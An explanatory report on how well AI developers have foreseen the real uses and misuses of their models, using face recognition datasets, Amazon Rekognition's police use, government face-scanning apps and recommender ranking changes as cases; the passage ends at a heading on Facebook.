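# How well AI developers have predicted the uses of their own models

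## What developers said to expect, and how to check it against what happened

AI developers usually publish an account of what a new model is for and how people might misuse it. The developer of a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write its own, may list drafting and summarising as the main uses and warn that spammers or propagandists might also use it. Some of what people actually did with the model becomes known months or years later, through the developer's own records, news reports or court cases. Comparing the early statements with these later findings shows how well developers can foresee the consequences of what they release. This matters because release plans, terms of use and legally required assessments all assume that someone can list the important uses in advance. The record goes back to the face recognition and recommender systems (software that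 chooses which posts, films or products to show a person) of the 2000s, and it now includes the chat assistants and image generators of 2026.

In this report, a *downstream use* is anything people or organisations do with a model, or with a product built on it, after the developer releases it. An *intended use* is one the developer names as a purpose of the model. An *out-of-scope use* is one the developer says the model is not for, whether or not the rules forbid it. *Misuse* is use that harms others or breaks the developer's rules. Out-of-scope use and misuse overlap only in part. For example, using a plant-identification model on photographs of birds is out of scope and will give useless results, but it isn't misuse.

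### What a release is, and what it lets a developer see

A trained model consists largely of its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer use it, and there are two main ways to do this. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet through an *API* (application programming interface). It can then log requests and answers and cut customers off, as it can with consumer products such as ChatGPT. Alternatively, the developer can post the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. With either method, the developer may choose a *staged release*, which expands in steps by model size, number of users or type of user, with a review between steps.

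Forecasts of a model's uses are much harder to check when the developer releases the weights than when it offers the model through an API. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer that releases the weights can no longer watch how people deploy the model, spot patterns of abuse, trace a harmful case back to its source or recall the weights. Some of the team work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so this is partly a developer's account of what it cannot see itself. An API lets the developer see more, but the paper says that providers' view of downstream use still "remains narrow". If a firm builds a tutoring app on a developer's API, for example, the developer can log the questions and answers but cannot tell whether a pupil used an essay as practice or handed it in as coursework.

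Researchers have partial methods for tracking the use of open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermark patterns that developers can embed in the weights, and methods for inferring whether one model was further trained from another. These techniques help identify the model behind a known use, but do little to find uses in the first place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that sites hosting models for download could publish download counts, and that firms running models for others could publish numbers of queries or users. These figures would show how widely a model has spread, but not what people do with it.

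The kind of release also changes who the users are. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) consider two hypothetical releases of the same chatbot by a research team. If the team releases a web demonstration, it can limit the number of users, but they may know nothing about how such systems fail. If the team posts the weights, it can hardly estimate how many people will use the model, though the skill needed to run it will probably keep most of the public out, at least until someone builds a product with it.

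### Where developers record their expectations

Developers state their expectations most systematically in the *model card*, a document published with a model to describe its uses, limits, tests and risks. (A *system card* does the same, often for a whole product and at greater length.) Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Their version is one or two pages long and has a section for intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. They based the out-of-scope part on the warning labels on food and toys, and one of their sample entries reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of one. There are now enough model cards to study statistically, and researchers have compared those on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with recorded harms.

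Mitchell and colleagues let developers define intended uses as broadly as they like, which can make model cards weak as forecasts. The card for a model that labels images can give labelling images as the intended use, which covers both sorting holiday pictures and scanning footage of a protest. A statement that broad can hardly turn out wrong, and readers learn very little from it about how the model will be used.

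Launch posts and advertising are more specific, but they focus on the uses that will sell the model. An executive's remark in an interview or a hearing may be the only place where a company guesses how big a use will become, but such remarks are improvised and shaped by the audience. A *usage policy*, the developer's rules on what users may do with a model, focuses on misuse instead. A ban is easy to add and may be useful in a later dispute, so a company's lawyers have reason to list misuses that nobody there particularly expects. An *impact assessment*, a structured study of a system's likely effects on people that should normally precede deployment, can go deeper, and European law adds the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". But the organisation that writes an assessment does not always have to publish it.

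Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must also disclose material risks in their filings, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face liability for misstatements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses these filings to check which AI harms companies had disclosed before they occurred. The filings are more sober than a launch post because of the legal liability. They are also narrower, because harm to outsiders belongs in a filing only if it threatens the company's finances.

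Statements of what users may do are much easier to find than evidence of what they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of disclosure. All 13 published their permitted, restricted and prohibited uses, but the average score was only 25% on the items about actual usage and 29% on those about the model's impact, such as which products and customers rely on it. IBM and Writer did well on both, which suggests that the others could disclose more if they chose.

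### Where the uses come to light

*Usage logs*, the developer's records of requests and answers, are the best evidence of ordinary use because they include the routine cases that make up most use and that no journalist would report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that a general-purpose model could in theory serve almost any field but will in practice have a particular pattern of use. It cites figures from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that show use concentrated on software development and technical writing. The drawback is that the developer holds the logs, chooses the categories and decides what to publish. The logs also don't show what happened after the answer, such as whether a customer sent an email the model drafted or threw it away.

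Several companies publish *threat reports* about people they have caught misusing their models. Many of these concern *influence operations*, which are covert and organised attempts to sway public opinion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A rising count may therefore mean more abuse or a larger team looking for it, and a company that reports nothing may not have looked. The reports presumably also under-represent careful abusers, who are less likely to be caught.

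*Incident databases*, public collections of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, do not depend on the developer's cooperation. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit reports and human editors to review them, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which sorts news stories automatically. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. They describe a series of filters that a case must pass through to be included: someone has to detect the harm and recognise AI as a cause, a record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it, and the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. Cases can be lost at every stage,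 and these losses compound.

Recorded incidents are an unrepresentative sample. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising and controversial stories, and that such data typically reflect how incidents are reported more than how often they occur. Problems that developers find in their own testing may also be missing, because companies have no incentive or general duty to disclose them, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Slow harms are the least likely to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion by one rarely produces a single event that anybody could report.

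The measured growth of a problem can depend on whether one counts database entries or conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. But they estimated that the twelve entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations, because a few were composite stories, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The count of conversations therefore grew several thousandfold, mostly because OpenAI chose to publish a figure.

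*Court records and other public documents*, such as police purchasing contracts or audits of government agencies, contain names, dates and often sworn testimony. But they appear late, and only where somebody had the means to sue or the right to request information. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is spread thinly across many borrowers, none of whom can afford a case, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

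Finally, researchers can take their own sample, through surveys or by collecting public posts, images or web pages. This *outside sampling* can reveal a use early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an analysis of a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported it. But the sample is of people who post in public, who may differ a good deal from those who do not.

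### Five tests of a prediction

With both kinds of record in hand, one can ask five things about a developer's expectations.

*Coverage* is the share of later observed uses that the developer had named in advance. *Precision* is the share of uses named in advance that were later observed. In an invented example, a developer names 8 possible misuses of a new model. Over the next three years, observers record 10 kinds of misuse, 6 of which match something on the developer's list.

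- Precision = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%
- Coverage = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

Listing more misuses can raise coverage but tends to lower precision. If the same developer had named 40 misuses, including all 10 that occurred, its coverage would have been 100% but its precision only 25%. A long list makes surprises less likely but is little help in deciding where to put safeguards.

*Prevalence* is how common a use is, either among all uses or among all recorded cases of misuse. Accounting for it can change how accurate a developer's predictions look. Suppose the 4 kinds of misuse that the invented developer missed make up 70% of the recorded cases. Coverage by kinds is still 60%, but coverage by cases is only 30%. Coverage by cases is usually the more interesting figure, but it is also less reliable because it is affected by every bias in how the cases were recorded.

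The fourth test is whether the developer predicted the right *actor*. Suppose it warns that foreign governments will forge documents with its model, but the forgers turn out to be tenants faking payslips. The developer predicted the misuse correctly, but safeguards against governments may not stop the tenants. The fifth test is *timing*. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists new or unintended uses among the things that can emerge only after deployment, and points to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and soon withdrew over its offensive output. Other effects appear more slowly, and Dinan and colleagues think the impact of a research model may take years, if not decades, to surface. Precision is therefore always provisional, since a predicted misuse that has not appeared by 2026 may appear in 2028.

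All five tests depend on how finely one sorts the uses. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted 1,901 incidents and the relevant companies' filings into 24 types of risk, and found that half the incidents belonged to a type that the company had disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The undisclosed share fell to 42% when they used seven broad domains instead, and to 26% when they counted any mention of any AI harm as a match. The companies' foresight was the same in all three calculations, so coverage figures from different studies are comparable only if their categories are about equally wide.

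Forecasters in other fields usually use a stricter measure, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A developer that gave a misuse a 90% chance would score 0.01 on that item if it happened and 0.81 if it did not. But developers almost never attach probabilities to their predictions. "Could be used for spam" is compatible with a chance of 2% or 95%, so no score can be computed from it. That leaves coverage and precision, which treat a confident warning and a passing mention alike. More broadly, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists probabilistic risk assessment, common in the nuclear and aerospace industries, among the methods that AI risk assessment does not yet widely use.

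### Three difficulties

Companies publish statements about expected uses for reasons besides forecasting. A company may leave out a use it expects because the use is embarrassing, or include one it doesn't expect to protect itself. Allmendinger and colleagues point to a precedent in cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to have breaches later, but the link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks regardless of their exposure. Something similar could happen to model cards as they become routine. A warning that matched a later event would then show that the company had published it, but not that anyone there believed it. Private emails and planning documents would be better evidence of belief, but outsiders can rarely read them before a lawsuit.

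A correct warning can also look like a false alarm because the developer acted on it. If a developer foresees spam and builds a filter that stops most of it, the spam never enters the record and the warning counts against the developer's precision, even though it was arguably the most useful forecast of all. Logs of blocked attempts would help show whether the filter worked or was never needed, as would a comparison with similar models that lack it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", that developers face before the event. Early safeguards may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can leave a risk neglected.

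Missing data is the hardest problem, because a use that nobody monitors looks the same as one that did not happen. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the main faults of raw incident counts, and they abstain when the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of a hundred. Any scoring of developers' warnings should be equally cautious and label a predicted misuse with no recorded case "unobserved" rather than "false". This matters most for open-weight models. A developer that posts its weights and hears of no abuse has learned little, and its list of predicted misuses may look less precise than a rival's only because the rival kept logs.

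## Face recognition, from research photographs to police and immigration work

Face recognition has one of the longest records for checking developers' expectations. Researchers were publishing collections of faces for others to use about a decade before Amazon supplied face search to a sheriff's office. Police and immigration officers now use such searches in the street.

### How a face becomes searchable

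A face recognition system finds the face in a photograph and uses a neural network to turn it into a *vector*, a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of training the network. The network holds a reference direction for each person in the training photographs, and training adjusts the network until a photograph's vector is closer to the right person's reference than to anyone else's, by a set margin. This takes many photographs of many different people, which is why large collections of faces are so valuable to developers.

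The system typically compares two faces by computing the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. *Verification* checks a face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. *Identification* searches for a face in a collection, and it is far more prone to error because every stored face is another chance of a false match. If 1 in 100,000 comparisons between different people passes the threshold, a search of 300,000 mugshots would return about three wrong people, and a search of 250 million government records would return about 2,500. A stricter threshold reduces these numbers but makes the system miss more of the people it should find.

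### Three collections of photographs

In 2007 researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of faces from Yahoo News articles, as a standard test for face verification. Its makers gave no purpose beyond the study of face recognition, according to *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021). Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million images of supposed celebrities, in 2016. They also named no particular application, but said that recognising celebrities "could be directly applied to a wide range of real scenarios". DukeMTMC, from the same year, used footage from cameras on Duke University's campus to test systems that follow several people from one camera to the next. Its makers were more specific about applications, and designed their performance measures for fields such as "sports, security, or surveillance".

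Many of the people pictured did not know they were in a dataset. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) recounts that the Microsoft team started from a list of a million people who were notable somewhere on the web and took images of 100,000 of them from search engines. The "celebrities" included journalists and privacy campaigners. At Duke, the cameras filmed students without their consent.

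To find out how the three datasets were used, Peng and colleagues collected more than 10,000 papers that cited them or datasets derived from them. From these they drew a sample of 946, stratified by year, and Peng checked whether each paper had used the data and in what form. Fewer than half had used it. The team also looked for derivatives, meaning altered versions of the datasets and models trained on them, and found 41. Of these, 21 enabled a new application that could raise ethical questions. For instance, one version of LFW added masks to the faces so that developers could work on recognising people who cover their faces. Seven other derivatives added labels for sensitive attributes such as gender, ethnicity or "attractiveness".

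A derivative dataset could easily become more widely used than the original. The sample contained 14 documented uses of DukeMTMC itself and 142 of DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version for recognising the same person again in different footage. Other researchers had made it from the existing annotations, apparently by an automatic process, which takes much less work than filming a campus. The people who decided what the most popular version was for had therefore not collected the data themselves.

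The licences did little to keep the data in research. MS-Celeb-1M's terms allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 software repositories offering models trained on it, of which only 3 passed on that restriction and 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. In online forums, developers asked whether they could sell products built on such models. One reply was that nearly everyone assumes dataset licences do not apply to trained models, because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They could see public repositories and forum posts, but not what companies ran internally.

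LFW moved from research to commercial use more slowly. In 2010 the best system scored 84.5% on LFW's easiest task, too low for most products, but by 2021 the best score was 99.9%. As accuracy rose, companies began using the test to promote their systems. Only 3 of the 38 results added to the LFW website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, twelve years after the release, LFW's maintainers added a disclaimer to the website saying that nobody should use LFW to conclude that a system is fit for a commercial purpose.

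The datasets were withdrawn too late for it to have much effect. In 2019 researchers and journalists reported that companies with ties to mass surveillance had used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC in published work, and the makers of both datasets took them down that April. Microsoft said "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's makers apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules, but the dataset's website disappeared without carrying the apology. In papers from 2020, Peng and colleagues still counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M, including derivatives of each. They had sampled a fifth of the papers, so the true totals probably run to hundreds. All but one of the DukeMTMC uses were of derivatives that its makers had not withdrawn. Some of these projects must have begun before April 2019, so the counts overstate how many researchers ignored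 the withdrawal.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the ethical effects of a dataset are hard to anticipate when it is created, but their own findings suggest that this is only partly true. Nobody in 2007 could have listed the derivatives, but the general direction was predictable, as they also acknowledge, because researchers build tests for problems that technology cannot yet solve, and products follow if a test succeeds. DukeMTMC's makers had named surveillance as an application, but like the makers of the other datasets, they had no plan for when such uses arrived. LFW is still in use. In April 2026 Babnik and colleagues listed it among the easy tests for a new training method, alongside harder ones built from surveillance and drone footage.

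### Rekognition and the sheriff's office

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched an image-analysis API called Rekognition in November 2016. In the launch post, *Amazon Rekognition*, AWS evangelist Jeff Barr suggested several uses. Customers could tag and search large photo collections, or compare a face on a webcam with a badge photo before letting an employee into a secure area. They could perform "visual surveillance" by inspecting photos for people "of interest or concern", or build billboards that collect demographic data about the people who look at them. Barr explained that the system reports confidence levels and that customers could decide how much precision they needed. He did not warn about mistaken identity or set rules on who could search for whom.

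The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, started discussing how to make its mugshots searchable that same month and adopted Rekognition in December, according to Government Technology's *Washington County, Ore., Adds Facial Recognition to Suite of Investigative Tools* (2017). Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff's Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects* reports that Chris Adzima, a systems analyst at the office, and his colleagues uploaded 300,000 mugshots dating back to 2001, which took about three days to index. For a blind test, a detective sent them 20 photographs of people whose identities he knew and they did not. They ran each photograph, picked the face in the results that they thought matched best, and got 15 of the 20 right. They then built an app so that deputies could search from the field. An early success was a suspect whose picture came from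 a self-checkout camera in a hardware shop.

Amazon published Adzima's own account on its AI blog on 15 June 2017, according to a public records request by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2018). The post's title mentioned identifying "persons of interest for law enforcement". That autumn, the company added video analysis. AWS's *Welcoming Amazon Rekognition Video* (2017) announced person tracking and live-stream analysis, demonstrated face and object detection on two stored music videos, and invited readers to imagine "all of the possible scenarios".

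In May 2018, after a six-month investigation, the ACLU released emails between Amazon staff and police. ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* reports that Amazon had helped Washington County and Orlando introduce Rekognition, and that Orlando was using it to search footage from its surveillance cameras. Amazon had encouraged police to run it on body-camera footage and expected "tracking people" to be a "common use". Agencies in California and Arizona had also shown interest, but nobody outside Amazon knew how many governments had bought the service.

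Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reported from the same emails that the county ran up to 20 searches a day. The online encyclopedia entry *Amazon Rekognition* gives a total of just over 1,000 searches for 2018, or about three a day on average. Barr had said at launch that the service was already analysing billions of images daily. The county's police searches were such a small share of Rekognition's traffic that a developer ranking uses by volume would have put them near the bottom, yet they led to the dispute that has defined the product since.

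### Did Amazon fail to foresee police use?

Trying Rekognition on suspects seems to have been the county's idea. In the encyclopedia entry, police use looks like an accident, because Amazon marketed a general-purpose tool and a county engineer decided to try it on suspects. Route Fifty (2017) likewise describes Adzima as looking for a faster and cheaper method and coming across Rekognition. But Amazon had included surveillance for "people of interest" in its first list of suggestions, and within seven months it was advertising the sheriff's work on its own blog. By May 2018 it had worked with two agencies and was seeking more. It is fair to say that Barr did not name the police as an actor in November 2016, but it is hard to argue that Amazon still did not expect them as customers after June 2017.

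Amazon's launch post did not mention that the use it named could go wrong. Error was a real possibility, since Adzima's team picked the wrong person, or failed to find the right one, in 5 of 20 cases. Abuse was foreseeable too. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had said publicly in 2011 that Google had built face search and shelved it for fear of misuse. Amazon also did not prepare its customers for the public reaction, which eventually did more than any technical finding to change the product's terms.

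Amazon first answered critics of Rekognition by pointing to its lawful uses. On 1 June 2018, its general manager for AI cited customers who had used the software to fight human trafficking and child exploitation and to find missing children, as well as the company's acceptable use policy, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon general manager of artificial intelligence highlights positive uses of Rekognition* (2018). These benefits may well be real, but they do not answer complaints about other uses. The policy required customers to obey the law, which restrains police very little where no law covers face searches. Amazon later conceded something close to this when it asked Congress for rules.

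In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%. In its second reply, Amazon said that 80% was fine for pictures of hot dogs or chairs, but that police should set at least 95%. It soon raised its recommendation to 99%.

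Amazon was right that a higher threshold would have removed many of the false matches, but this defends the product in use only if police follow the advice. Route Fifty had reported in 2017 that Washington County's matches came with "no less than 80 percent accuracy", which looks like a description of the default threshold. In January 2019 the sheriff's office told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold. Its staff looked at the top candidates, whatever their scores. Amazon had predicted the use and apparently the user, but it had misjudged how that user would operate the system, even though it was working closely with the office and had published its methods.

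### The moratorium and the terms of 2026

After a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd in May 2020, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition. In its two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company exempts organisations that rescue trafficking victims and trace missing children, and hopes that Congress will use the year to pass rules. The statement does not mention wrong matches or racial bias. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* attributes the halt to years of pressure from civil society groups and investors, and to research by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji that found racial and gender bias in Rekognition and similar products.

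The moratorium was narrower than the announcement suggested. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that the limitation to "criminal investigations" first appeared in archived copies of the service terms on 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. In January 2024, a government inventory showed that the FBI was setting up Rekognition to look for nudity, weapons and explosives in lawfully acquired images and videos. Amazon said that the service had many functions besides face comparison and that nothing in the inventory showed a breach. The FBI declined to say whether it could use the face functions, and Amazon did not directly answer whether the moratorium covers federal agencies.

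The moratorium remains in the AWS service terms of May 2026, which bar "police departments" from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. The terms also set separate rules for any "law enforcement agency" that does use it in such investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency takes any action that affects someone's civil liberties, and the agency must publish a description of its use. Sustained surveillance of a particular person requires a court order or a similar independent review, unless someone is in danger of death or serious harm. AWS added these conditions in the nearly ten years after its 2016 launch post, in which Barr included surveillance in a list of ideas to get customers started.

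Amazon could impose a halt because Rekognition runs on Amazon's computers. Microsoft had no such control over models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which stayed on public repositories after the company removed the photographs. But a supplier can close only its own service, and Willamette Week noted that police in Gresham, also in Oregon, had bought similar technology from another company in April 2018.

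### Companies that held back, and Clearview AI

Unlike Amazon, Google said in December 2018 that its cloud business would not offer general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. The ACLU's campaign had already drawn attention to those questions, so the decision is weaker evidence of foresight than Schmidt's remark seven years earlier. In June 2020, two days before Amazon's moratorium, IBM told Congress that it was giving up general-purpose face recognition. The same week, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not been selling the technology to police and would not until there was a national law, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. These firms had much of the same technical knowledge as Amazon but chose differently,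 which suggests that they disagreed more about acceptable risk and commercial interest than about what was likely to happen.

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, built a face search tool before it knew who would buy it. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in January 2020 that its founders had scraped some three billion photographs from social media and other sites. They had considered selling the tool to people vetting babysitters, to security guards in lobbies and to hotels that wanted to greet guests by name. They settled on the police, and the company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the app in the previous year. A legal settlement in 2022 barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies in the United States. Its early pitches were poor forecasts of who would use the app, although the basic function, putting a name to a stranger's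 face, never changed.

### Arrests on the strength of a match

By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) had linked more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States to face recognition. That is almost certainly an undercount, since a suspect may never learn that a search produced their name. The cases show how the errors happen, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody publishes a national total of searches.

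One of the worst cases of mistaken facial recognition began in Fargo, North Dakota. US marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). She spent six months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Her central allegation is that police treated the search result as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, 2026).

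Alain Vizcay Osorio makes a similar complaint in Kentucky. Police in the city of Florence arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His suit alleges that department policy treated a match only as a lead and that the detective failed to verify it. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Another suit, in Reno, Nevada, concerns a match that involved a private security system. Burt (2026) says in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers.

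In each of these cases the plaintiff is suing the police. Amazon's terms also leave the decision to a trained officer who examines the evidence independently, which allegedly nobody did in Fargo or Florence. A developer that writes such a rule has foreseen the error. But the rule works only if officers keep looking for reasons to doubt a plausible match, and in Florence, if the complaint is accurate, a written policy requiring this was not enough.

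### Immigration enforcement in the street

The largest recent expansion has come from the US government, which built its own apps around records it already held. In June 2025, leaked emails revealed Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers scan a stranger's face. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* explains that ICE was reusing data collected when people enter or leave the country. Clearview, by contrast, does not necessarily have access to government databases. Agents used Mobile Fortify during a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, a critical commentary by Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), argues that the tool turned immigration enforcement into a wider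 dragnet that also reached citizens.

A version for local police followed. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, first reported an internal privacy document describing it, and NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) gives the details. The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, including visa files and a service that airports use to verify international travellers. It either tells the officer not to detain the person or supplies a code for getting more information from ICE. The government keeps every photograph for 15 years. The app is likely to go to officers in a programme that includes about 1,300 police agencies. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates the launch to 24 September 2025, more than eight months before the public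 heard of it. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that the app is believed to be Mobile Fortify under another name, though NPR could not establish whether the two use the same technology.

When the ACLU published Amazon's emails in May 2018, Nicole Ozer, the group's technology director in California, warned that governments would use face recognition to track protesters and target immigrants. Both have since happened, with software other than Amazon's. Officers scan faces to check immigration status. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that his department had used the technology on protesters and had recognised some of the same people at demonstrations in Oregon and New Jersey. Ozer had no access to Amazon's logs or sales forecasts. She made her prediction by asking what the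 buyers wanted to do, and Amazon was at least as well placed to ask that.

The department maintains that its methods are constitutional and respect civil liberties. In its privacy document, it acknowledges that officers may photograph people who are not removable, "including U.S. citizens", which makes it more open about the app's reach than most developers are in their publications. The government went ahead after putting at least this unwanted consequence in writing, and the system stores citizens' photographs for as long as everyone else's. NPR also reports cases in which ICE detained people whom the technology had wrongly identified.

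## Recommender systems: what ranking changes were meant to do and what followed

Every Rekognition customer had an account with Amazon and chose to run a search. The users of a recommender system include the people who scroll through a feed and, less obviously, the publishers, political parties and sellers who rely on it to reach an audience. When a platform changes its ranking, this second group changes what it posts. Platforms often announce large ranking changes along with the effects they expect, and leaked documents, experiments and lawsuits have since revealed a good deal about what followed.

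### How a platform ranks a feed

A platform has far more posts available for each person than anyone could read. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains that Facebook gathers the posts from a person's friends, Pages and Groups, leaves out those flagged for breaking its rules, and uses thousands of "signals" to predict how the person will respond to each of the rest. The signals include what the person has liked, shared or commented on before. To turn the predictions into an order, a system can multiply the probability of each action by a weight and add the results:

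score = (probability of a like × weight of a like) + (probability of a comment × weight of a comment) + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top. Real systems add many more terms to the score. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes.

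Ranking weights matter a great deal, and platforms seldom publish them. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, revealed some of Facebook's. From 2018 Facebook gave each post points for the "meaningful" interaction it produced, and arranged the feed to encourage as much of it as possible. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

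Here is a simplified example with two invented posts, using the weights for likes and comments and ignoring everything else.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score on likes alone | Score with comments at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Provocative | 4% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 |

On likes alone, the calm post ranks well above the provocative one. The provocative post overtakes it once a comment is worth more than 4 likes, and ranks far ahead when a comment is worth 30. The formula also ignores what a comment says, so an insult counts as much as a thank-you. Likewise, it gives every emoji reaction the same weight, including the angry face. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook valued reactions at five times a like because they suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression.

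### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching instead of those that attracted the most clicks. In a post for video makers, YouTube said that the old system had rewarded videos that people opened and then abandoned, such as those with thumbnails showing cleavage. The new system would suggest videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. YouTube was explicit about its commercial aim, and thought it had plenty of room to grow, because people were watching more than 4 billion hours of YouTube a month but the average household also watched several hours of television a day.

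When YouTube extended the change to its search results, it said it expected viewing time to rise across the site. This was a safe forecast, because its own experiments had already shown less clicking and more watching. YouTube had less support for its claim about what the extra hours meant: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". The only evidence it offered was further viewing figures, which would look the same whether viewers were satisfied or had watched for longer than they intended.

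Some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood the system and should make videos people wanted to watch and avoid "questionable optimization strategies". It also promised them much more data on watch time. By 2012, YouTube had seen creators fill the site with misleading thumbnails under one ranking rule and adapt to its replacement within months. It treated this adaptation as a mistake that better information would correct, although the same information would also help creators to optimise successfully.

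It is less certain than commonly believed that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to politically extreme videos, the most famous side effect that commentators and researchers have attributed to them. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, so deliberate choice may explain much of the viewing.

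### Facebook promotes "meaningful social interactions"

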